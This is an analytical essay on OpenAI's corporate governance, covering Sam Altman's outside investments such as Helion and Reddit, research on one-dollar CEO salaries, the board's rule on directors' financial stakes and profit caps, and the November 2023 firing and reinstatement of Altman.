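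If Altman owns part of a supplier, a contract with OpenAI can make his share more valuable, and he can borrow against it. Investors who want OpenAI's goodwill may favor his other companies, and start-ups may let him invest early because they want to know the head of OpenAI. The job also gives him reputation and power, which estimates of his wealth do not include.

### What Altman owns

Altman built much of his portfolio while he ran Y Combinator. Burleigh (2025), in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*, lists early investments of $100,000 each in Airbnb and Uber, and reports that Altman's funds had backed more than 400 companies by 2024. Most have no known connection with OpenAI. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal identified at least ten of the companies that had deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile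 account of the newspaper's findings.

The known cases differ greatly in size. Apart from Reddit's, the values below are for the end of 2025.

| Company | Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.65 billion | Power agreements in 2024 and 2026; OpenAI refused to invest |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A commercial deal |
| Reddit (online forums) | Over $600 million when it listed in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 |
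| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A partnership |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Held through his family office | Talks, but no reported deal |
| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | None, but he sits on the board | OpenAI announced an investment in 2026 |

Altman may gain little from a big contract. His Cerebras stake rose more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, according to 新智元, but that would still make it worth only about $20 million. Helion matters far more because it accounts for most of the money on the list and Altman owns roughly a third of the company.

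### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman first invested in 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ), became chairman in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021. The company missed its 2024 target of producing more electricity than its machine consumed, and later began to run short of cash.

Altman then proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint. Helion expected to raise up to $1 billion in the funding round at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in its previous round, announced in January 2025.

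At those prices, a 1 percent stake in Helion would have risen from $54 million to $350 million, a gain of $296 million. If the $35 billion included $1 billion of new money, dilution would have reduced the gain to $286 million. Altman's $1.65 billion stake was about 31 percent of the company, so he stood to gain roughly $9 billion on paper. Forbes estimated his net worth at about $4 billion that May.

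OpenAI's $500 million would have bought only about 1.4 percent of Helion. The share price mattered much more to Altman than the amount invested, because a new price in a private funding round changes the paper value of everyone's shares. He could not have sold his one-third stake in an unproven fusion company at that price, but he could have borrowed more against the stake.

Some employees were unnerved by the request, and those considering it doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI refused to invest, but it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, as much as 25 Hoover Dams generate. Helion then cited the agreement when it approached other investors.

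In June 2026 Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, led the round, and Helion did not name OpenAI among the investors. At that valuation, the 1.4 percent stake in Helion that Altman had wanted OpenAI to buy for $500 million would have been worth about $220 million. OpenAI's backing might have raised the valuation, but OpenAI's staff had good reason to hesitate.

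新智元 puts Altman's stake in Helion after the round at $4.1 billion or more, a gain of about $2.5 billion since the end of 2025. How much of that gain he owes to OpenAI is unknown. The power agreement probably helped, but Helion also had an earlier agreement to sell electricity to Microsoft, and its latest machine had set a company record for plasma temperature.

Altman also asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank joined Helion's January 2025 round, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. Son had an obvious reason to please Altman, though he may simply have liked Helion. Keeping Altman out of OpenAI's own decisions about Helion would not have removed that reason.

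### Reddit, Stoke Space and the credit line

Altman helped negotiate OpenAI's 2024 deal to use Reddit's content while he owned a large stake in Reddit. A 10 percent rise from Reddit's share price on its first day of trading would have added about $60 million to the value of his stake. Molo called this an obvious conflict. Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew most about the matter. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve the final terms.

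In the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket company Stoke Space, or take a controlling stake in it, to build data centres in space. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, now the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI told the Journal that those talks had ended, although discussions of a launch agreement continued in 2026. Altman may have been motivated more by rivalry with Musk than by money. Stoke would have put him in competition with Musk's SpaceX, and Merge Labs, in which he owns nothing, competes with Musk's Neuralink.

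Altman has pledged start-up shares to JPMorgan as security for a credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies. If a bank lent 20 cents for every dollar of shares, a $9 billion rise in their value would let him borrow $1.8 billion more without selling any shares or paying tax on the gain. The loan also gives him a reason to worry about falling valuations, because a lender may then ask for more security or its money back.

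Until 2024 Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies using money from Microsoft and other outside backers. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement and said he had no financial interest in the fund. That year it transferred control to one of the fund's partners. If OpenAI's account is right, the fund gave Altman influence over other start-ups but no profit.

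The court exhibit and Altman's testimony establish that he held large stakes in companies that made deals with OpenAI. The accounts of the Helion investment proposal and the Stoke talks come mainly from people who spoke to the Journal anonymously. No one has shown that OpenAI chose a worse supplier or paid too much because Altman owned part of it. 新智元 emphasizes that 45 percent of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties, but those parties included Microsoft and other investors that sell OpenAI computing power, so the figure is not evidence that Altman profited.

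### What his recusals covered

Altman acquired his Reddit stake and his first Helion shares before those companies made deals with OpenAI, which is the usual defence of his investments. But he invested $375 million in Helion two years after becoming OpenAI's chief executive, and he joined its January 2025 round after the companies had signed their first power agreement. By then he had a much better idea of how much electricity OpenAI would need, which he could not have known in 2015.

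Altman also says he recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. He testified that he was recused "on both sides" of the 2024 Helion agreement and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reports.

This left him free to suggest and argue for a deal. He told the court that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He chaired Helion's board until March 2026, even though he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Employees assessing their chief executive's proposal know what he wants, even if he is absent when they decide.

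OpenAI's refusal to invest is the best evidence that its safeguards work, because Altman runs the company and wanted the deal, which could have made him billions. But some employees avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court, and a board can more easily overlook objections that aren't in writing.

Some of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments. The new board created an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stricter policy, but never published the details (Business Today, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO*, 2026). So outsiders cannot tell whether Altman must disclose every holding, or whether he may pitch a company he partly owns to the employees who will assess it.

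### The inquiries of 2026

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for a briefing on the audit committee and for every OpenAI conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. Its chairman, James Comer, wanted to know whether nonprofits' money was inflating the value of companies their executives had invested in. His letter's account of the Helion proposal came from news reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

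Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before a stock market listing. Pension funds and small investors could come to own OpenAI shares automatically through index funds, and would then bear the cost of any self-dealing (The Decoder, *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*). The SEC declined to comment. The trial did not settle the matter either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

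A listing would probably reveal more than any of these inquiries has so far. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose significant dealings with businesses in which their executives have a material interest. OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially in May 2026, but it need not publish it until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) quotes the company as saying that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company".

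### What happens when chief executives take one dollar

Finance researchers have studied a similar sacrifice, the one-dollar salary. In *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?*, Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang (2011) identified 50 chief executives of American companies who took a salary of a dollar or less between 1992 and 2005. They compared these companies with 246 others in the same industries.

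Executives who took a $1 salary earned about as much in total as their peers, because 78 percent received shares or options. On average they gave up $610,000 in salary and gained $2 million in equity pay, according to The Hustle's *Why some of America’s top CEOs take a $1 salary*. Thirty percent were on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, compared with under 5 percent of their peers. Their companies' shareholders did poorly afterwards.

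The study concludes that the low salary is mostly camouflage. A powerful chief executive gives up the most visible part of his pay, and people then look less closely at his other pay or at company money spent on his favourite investments. One executive in the business called the dollar salary "good personal marketing that's worth a fortune in publicity". *One dollar CEOs*, a later paper by the same researchers (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2020), found that companies paid these executives more in total than their peers, while shareholders earned lower returns. The lower returns were concentrated in companies that were not restructuring and those with overconfident or entrenched chief executives.

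Other researchers are more charitable. Hamm, Jung and Wang (2015), in *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, examined 93 chief executives at 91 companies between 1993 and 2011. They found evidence that the one-dollar salary was a real gesture of sacrifice at companies in crisis and a signal of better results to come at growing ones. Danielova and Liao, in *The curious case of one-dollar CEO salaries*, found that share prices rose when an announcement suggested that the pay change would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. This does not contradict the poor long-term returns, because investors can react favourably at first even if the company later disappoints.

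These executives gave up a large salary, but Altman gave up equity too. They owned about 10 percent of their companies on average and had most of their wealth in them. An executive with a 10 percent stake lost about $100,000 if he wasted a million dollars of company money on a pet project, whereas Altman loses nothing directly when OpenAI wastes money. In some ways he is closer to the 21 executives whom Loureiro and colleagues excluded because other businesses were paying them, although no other business is known to pay him for running OpenAI.

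But owning OpenAI shares would not have removed Altman's conflict over Helion. Suppose he had owned 7 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had paid $500 million for Helion shares worth $220 million. His part of the $280 million loss would have been about $20 million, compared with a paper gain of $9 billion. He would need to sell his Helion stake or stay out of the whole discussion to remove a conflict that large.

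### How much the offsets weaken the signal

Altman could have accepted OpenAI equity and kept his outside investments. Brockman, for example, has a large OpenAI stake and also owns parts of two start-ups that Altman backed. Altman's other holdings were therefore not a reward for refusing equity, and subtracting their full value from the cost of his refusal would be a mistake.

Even the gains that OpenAI may have helped create are fairly small compared with what Altman gave up. If the power agreement caused all of his $2.5 billion gain on Helion in 2026, which is unlikely, that gain would be about a twelfth of the lower estimate, $30 billion. Refusing equity may have helped him by making people less suspicious of his other interests, as the camouflage theory predicts. If so, it had stopped working by 2026, when reporters and politicians were asking about his outside investments partly because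 he had no OpenAI shares.

The investments do more to undermine one of his reasons for refusing equity. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reports that he said he did not want wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. Yet he owns a third of Helion, which hopes to power AI data centres. If OpenAI held back a dangerous model, and investors then expected less demand for electricity and valued Helion a tenth lower, he would lose about $400 million. A 7 percent stake in OpenAI would expose him to far larger losses, but his finances still depend partly on how fast AI grows. *Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments* (Mascarenhas) reports that he has also said he didn't need the money. That explanation fits his portfolio better, but it shows less about his commitment to safety.

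The benefit most closely tied to Altman's refusal of equity is the influence that came with his seat as a disinterested director. OpenAI's limit on directors' financial interests applied only to stakes in its own for-profit arm, so a director could own a third of a possible supplier and still count as disinterested.

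## OpenAI's rule that most directors hold no financial stake

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it put the nonprofit's board in charge and allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the arm at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, which OpenAI said included any payout to investors or employees.

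### What the board controlled

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect directors but cannot give them orders. OpenAI's nonprofit had more direct control because it wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the company with the power to run the for-profit arm. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this also gave the public some protection, since the attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit could step in if its board let the for-profit arm abandon the mission.

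The board could also dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes January 2016 bylaws that let the board remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's employment contract. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, which said a simple majority was enough. Four directors used this power to remove Altman in November 2023. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars by then, but Confino (2023) wrote during the crisis that Microsoft still couldn't tell OpenAI what to do.

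The board's most unusual power was to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI (2025) defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licences covered only technology that came before AGI, so the directors could have cut off their largest investor from OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that AGI had arrived. They would have had to decide which work counts and how to measure performance at it, which left them a lot of discretion but would also have given Microsoft many grounds to challenge the decision in court.

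### What investors agreed to

Every investor and employee with a stake signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in. OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* recounts that in a later version, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for employees' units, begins with a similar warning that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without owing its members anything.

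The warnings protected the board, because investors who had signed them would struggle to sue over a decision to hold back a profitable model. Investors still expected to profit. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, roughly seven times as much, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

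OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns with each investor, and expected later investors to accept a lower cap than the first round's 100 times their investment. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's target would be consistent with a single-digit cap, though it may have been only a forecast.

Besides leaving more money for the nonprofit, a cap on returns can make investors more cautious. Suppose an investor has put in $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion. A careful launch is certain to make her stake worth $1 billion. A rushed launch is equally likely to make it worth $5 billion or nothing. Without the cap, the rushed launch is worth $2.5 billion to her on average, so she would push for it. The cap lowers that average to $500 million, so she would prefer to wait. But the cap has this effect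 only when her stake is close to the limit. While the company is small, she keeps nearly all of any gain and has the usual reasons to hurry.

### Would the rule have let Altman hold equity?

A minority means fewer than half, so a board of eight could include at most three directors with stakes, and a board of six at most two.

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for OpenAI. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. (TechCrunch listed Sue Yoon instead of Zilis at the time.) By November 2023 there were six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman and Sutskever held stakes.

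| Board | Most who could hold stakes | Holders if Altman had equity | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight directors, March 2019 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 2 | 3 | No |
| The six plus another director without a stake | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The 2019 result depends on how OpenAI treated Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was one of the first investors. If the foundation's investment counted as his own stake, he, Brockman and Sutskever already filled the three places for directors with a stake, and adding Altman would have exceeded the limit. OpenAI probably did not count it, since the foundation's gains would go to charity.

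Altman's indirect interest through Y Combinator raises a similar problem. He called it "immaterial" (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*), but the announcement of the rule did not mention an exception for small stakes. If the Y Combinator interest counted, three of the six directors had stakes in November 2023 and OpenAI was already breaking its rule. Altman told the same audience in June 2023 that he had wondered about taking "one share of equity" so that people would stop asking why he had none. On the board of six, even one share would have made him the third director with a stake and broken the rule.

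Altman's practical reason for having no equity was that the board needed disinterested members. Given the number of directors with and without a stake, this is quite believable for late 2023 but less so for 2019, when he probably could have held equity without breaking the rule. He may have wanted a margin in case an outside director resigned, and he may also have wanted Brockman and Sutskever to hold the stakes instead, since he had said in 2017 that he cared most that those two were motivated. But the board chose its own members and could have made room for him by adding one disinterested director, so the rule alone cannot explain why he still had no equity years later.

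Holding equity would also have barred Altman from voting on payouts to investors and other conflicts between profit and mission, as it did Brockman and Sutskever. The four directors who could vote on these questions in November 2023 were Altman, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. If a majority of those four decided such a question, it took three votes, so Altman and one ally could block a proposal. If he had owned shares, any two of the three outside directors could have passed it without him.

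OpenAI's rule depended on whether directors owned part of the company, not on whether they worked for it. Four of the six directors passed that test in 2023, but only three were outsiders. The fourth was the chief executive, so the rule treated him as someone who could check OpenAI's commercial interests, although he had reasons other than money to want the company to grow.

### Who could change the rule and the cap

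Under the 2016 bylaws, OpenAI's directors were also its only members. As members, they elected and removed directors, and only they could amend the bylaws. They did not need the consent of investors, employees or donors.

The directors also did not need a large majority to change the bylaws. A meeting was valid if more than half of the directors attended, and a majority of those present could decide. On a board of six, three directors could therefore have changed the bylaws at a meeting of four. The directors had presumably amended the bylaws by March 2019, because the board then had eight members and the 2016 version allowed at most seven.

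The rule on stakes is newer than those bylaws, and OpenAI's announcement did not say which document contained it. If OpenAI put it in the bylaws and kept the old amendment clause, the board could repeal it alone. If it was in the profit-making arm's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 was not public, investors may have had to agree to any change. Requiring their consent would have been a weak safeguard, because they had little reason to defend a rule meant to stop people with a financial interest from controlling the board. An attorney general could have objected, but only the directors were well placed to protect the rule from day to day.

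OpenAI's founders were more firmly bound not to take the nonprofit's money than to keep a board on which most directors had no financial stake. Their 2015 certificate of incorporation stated that the nonprofit's property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, as tax law requires of charities. But OpenAI warned that it might update the 2019 structure, which included the rule on directors' stakes.

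The cap was part of OpenAI's contracts with investors, so the board could not simply have lowered it for people who had already invested. Raising it was easier, since no investor would refuse a higher limit. A higher cap would leave less for the nonprofit, which was entitled to everything above it, and the nonprofit's own board controlled OpenAI's side of those contracts.

OpenAI reportedly loosened the cap. *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 Economist article, mentions a "rule change" that would raise the limit by 20 percent a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* also cites a report by The Information, and adds that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged the change.

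If the cap rose by 20 percent a year, a limit of 100 times the investment would become about 207 times after four years and 619 times after ten. An investor whose stake was still below the limit would never reach it if the stake grew by less than 20 percent a year, and few large companies grow faster than that for long. The cap would still have existed, but in time it might have taken very little from anyone.

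Neither account names who approved the change. The nonprofit controlled the manager of the profit-making arm, so either the nonprofit's board agreed or someone it had authorized did. Moving money from the nonprofit to investors is a clear conflict of interest, so under OpenAI's own rule only directors without stakes should have voted on it. They may have decided that OpenAI could not raise enough money otherwise. If so, they gave up some of the nonprofit's future income to keep the company growing, which investors would also have liked.

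The timing suggests that OpenAI's commitment to capping profits weakened as the caps came closer to limiting investors' returns. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $1 billion to $5 billion, their stakes would have reached the cap of 100 times the purchase price when it was worth $100 billion to $500 billion, ignoring dilution. OpenAI's value was in that range by September 2024, and the company removed the caps altogether 13 months later.

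### The board's dependence on other people

The directors had legal power, and most of them had no money to lose by using it. They also elected their own successors, which kept investors from packing the board but meant that the founders' early choices could shape it for years. The 2017 registration form lists only three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, who was also OpenAI's president. If the directors chose badly, no shareholder or member of the public could vote them out. Danish industrial foundations have the same weakness, though a public authority must approve important changes to their charters.

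The board also relied on managers for information. The bylaws let any director inspect the nonprofit's books, but a part-time director has to know what to look for. The bylaws also protected directors who relied in good faith on officers' reports, so trusting a misleading report carried little legal risk. The directors had few staff of their own to check with, because the nonprofit's employees had moved to the for-profit arm. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, points out that these employees all had an interest in the for-profit.

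The nonprofit exercised even its formal control through Altman. He signed the 2023 Aestas agreement as chief executive of OpenAI GP, the company through which the nonprofit managed the commercial business, and also on behalf of the members, because OpenAI GP held their power of attorney. Such signatures are common in company paperwork and aren't evidence that he misused his position, but they do show how much the directors depended on the person they were supposed to supervise.

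The board's legal powers did not free it from OpenAI's need for money. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the 2023 crisis, told the jury in 2026 that he was not sure OpenAI would exist as it does today without Microsoft's investment, Courthouse News reports. Microsoft had no vote, so the directors could ignore its wishes about a particular model. But Microsoft could decline to fund the next one, and employees who disliked the board's decision could leave.

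## Employee equity and the reversal of Altman's firing in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Nobody had the power to overrule the directors, but they reversed their decision after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Many of those employees expected to sell part of their stakes for large sums soon, so the episode is a good test of whether directors without a financial stake can govern a company whose staff have one.

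### How four directors came to fire him

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left in quick succession, he took his concerns to the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At their request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

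Toner gave her own examples in a 2024 interview, printed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave it wrong information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. He told the jury in 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

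A quarrel over Toner's research made the distrust worse. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published the CSET brief on costly signals, which was kinder to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Altman was unhappy about it, partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner says the paper's content had nothing to do with the firing, and that she was concerned instead that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that the jury at the trial heard that Altman had told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied saying so.

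Sutskever had some sympathy with Altman's complaint. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported asking Toner to leave. By her account, the outside directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman, so the dispute probably made them more certain of a decision they were close to making. The dispute also threatened the majority they needed. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, and if an ally of his had taken Toner's seat first, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed.

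### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They had told almost no one except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side, and had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

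The board announced the firing on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but giving no example. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors also removed Brockman from the board and that he quit the company in protest.

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up the papers for a new company that could employ the people leaving OpenAI. That weekend, OpenAI's directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over running OpenAI. Toner thought the option was worth considering, but Sutskever was very unhappy about it. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

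OpenAI's executives meanwhile told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity rather than its own survival, but it can't have reassured employees. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think OpenAI was in them.

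On Sunday Murati moved to rehire Altman, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and issued a statement standing by their decision to fire Altman. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30am he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she wrote back, "Sam this is very bad." He said he was still willing to walk away if that would help.

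The staff letter was the deciding factor in Altman's return. Its signers threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman. They complained about how the board had fired Altman and that it had replaced Murati within two days. Murati's name came first on the letter, and Sutskever signed it days after signing the dismissal. Field counts more than 750 signatures, and OpenAI's chairman later said that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. Press reports at the time put the staff at about 770, which would mean that roughly 97 percent signed.

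On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026), Sutskever voted for this because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt). Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

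Altman did not get everything he wanted. He had no seat on the new board at first, and he had to accept an investigation. Toner points out that staff had heard they must choose between a board picked by Altman and the end of the company, and that neither happened. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when it also elected three new directors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann. GeekWire reports that Nadella had also objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

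### What employees stood to lose

In 2023, OpenAI's employees held units that entitled them to part of the company's future profits, up to a limit, rather than ordinary shares. They could not sell these units on a stock market, so employees who wanted cash had to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy from staff at a set price. One was in preparation when the board fired Altman. According to news reports, it would have valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year.

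If a hypothetical employee's units were worth $1 million when OpenAI was valued at $27 billion, they would be worth about $3.2 million before tax at a valuation of $86 billion. If the offer let her sell half, she would receive about $1.6 million before tax.

| What happens | Cash | Units she still holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
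| The sale fails and OpenAI's value falls back to $27 billion | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| OpenAI falls apart | None | None | None |

Suppose she thinks that, without Altman, OpenAI is equally likely to fall apart or to survive at the lower value. Her units are then worth $500,000 to her on average. If she thinks his return would give the sale a 90 percent chance of going ahead, and that OpenAI would otherwise survive at the lower value, they are worth about $3 million. His return is therefore worth about $2.5 million to her, whatever she thinks of his honesty.

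The founders had far more at stake. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever disclosed at the trial that his holding was worth about $5 billion in November 2025. That was about 1 percent of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation the month before. If he held a similar percentage in 2023, his stake was worth about $860 million at the price of the planned sale. He nevertheless testified that on the day after the firing he was not concerned about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought it was worth.

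### How a board with the votes lost

The directors had every legal power they needed, but they lost anyway, in roughly these steps.

1. Employees could resign. Most of what made OpenAI valuable was their skill, and the board could not order them to stay.
2. Resigning one at a time would have been a weak threat. An employee who left alone would have lost a good job, and an exodus would have made everybody's units worthless, including those of the people who left.
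3. Microsoft removed much of that cost by offering to hire all of them. The American Bazaar reports Nadella's testimony that bringing over Altman and his team could have cost nearly $25 billion. That is 29 percent of $86 billion, which suggests that Microsoft expected to replace at least some of the equity they would leave behind.
4. Once employees expected their colleagues to go, staying became the riskier choice, since a half-empty laboratory would struggle to train the next model or find a buyer for anybody's units.
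5. Microsoft and the venture capitalists who had invested in OpenAI pressed for Altman's return, as Time notes. They had no votes, but the company needed their money.

When the board fired Altman on Friday, it was choosing between him and another chief executive. By Monday, the choice was whether he would run OpenAI under a nonprofit board or work at Microsoft with most of the same researchers and no nonprofit board. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably prefer to bring him back to OpenAI.

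Toner's testimony supports this account. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She also said it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella said he wanted to keep the team from setting up a rival company or going to other employers, and to help the board "get control of their own employees". These accounts are compatible, because the offer protected Microsoft's investment and also weakened the board, whether or not Nadella intended it to.

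Nobody knows how many people would have left. Signing the letter carried little risk if the board gave in, so 750 signatures do not prove that 750 people would have moved to Microsoft. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", which suggests that the threat alone had not changed their minds by Monday morning.

### Did money decide it?

Toner named money as only one of several reasons employees fell in line, though she had reason to blame greed. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team, needed the job or cared about the work.

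Money better explains why employees wanted Altman back than why so many of them signed the letter. The hypothetical employee would gain $2.5 million if Altman returned, but one signature among 750 would hardly change the odds of that. Someone who cared only about money could have left the signing to others. Few employees held back, which suggests that signing was easy, that not signing was uncomfortable, or that most people believed what the letter said.

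Loyalty to Altman is one possible explanation for why employees signed the letter, and the one most flattering to him. Hundreds of employees supported him online that weekend, and many posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people. But employees could sign without admiring him much. Murati signed first, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him, and she later testified that the problems with his management continued after he came back.

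The evidence that the board failed to explain itself is much stronger. Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Nadella told the court he couldn't get clear answers from the directors, Courthouse News reports. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the reporter Keach Hagey, says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go. The directors had a 52-page memo but did not show it to those executives and employees. Toner blames Murati for part of this, because Murati never told her team that her own complaints had helped cause the firing. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that her own support could decide it, Field reports.

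The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view of the process. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm's review found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had hurried, given important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry, and not expected the firing to destabilise the company. It also found that their reasons had nothing to do with product safety or the pace of development. These findings call for some caution, because Taylor and Summers, who joined the board as part of the settlement, chose the firm, as OpenAI (2023) announced, and the company never released the full report. But Sutskever also criticised the process, calling it "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience.

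Peer pressure is harder to judge. Toner said employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid of what he might do if he stayed in power. She was explaining her own defeat, though, and people who kept quiet out of fear would have left little evidence. Still, with over 700 names on a public letter, colleagues could easily notice whose was missing.

Employees also had reason to doubt the board's judgement. By Monday they had their third chief executive in four days, and at least some executives had heard Toner say that destroying the company could serve the mission. Much of the case against Altman was second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he had believed Murati without speaking to several of the people named in his memo, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Few employees could have known this at the time, so it helps justify their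 doubts but does little to explain why they had them.

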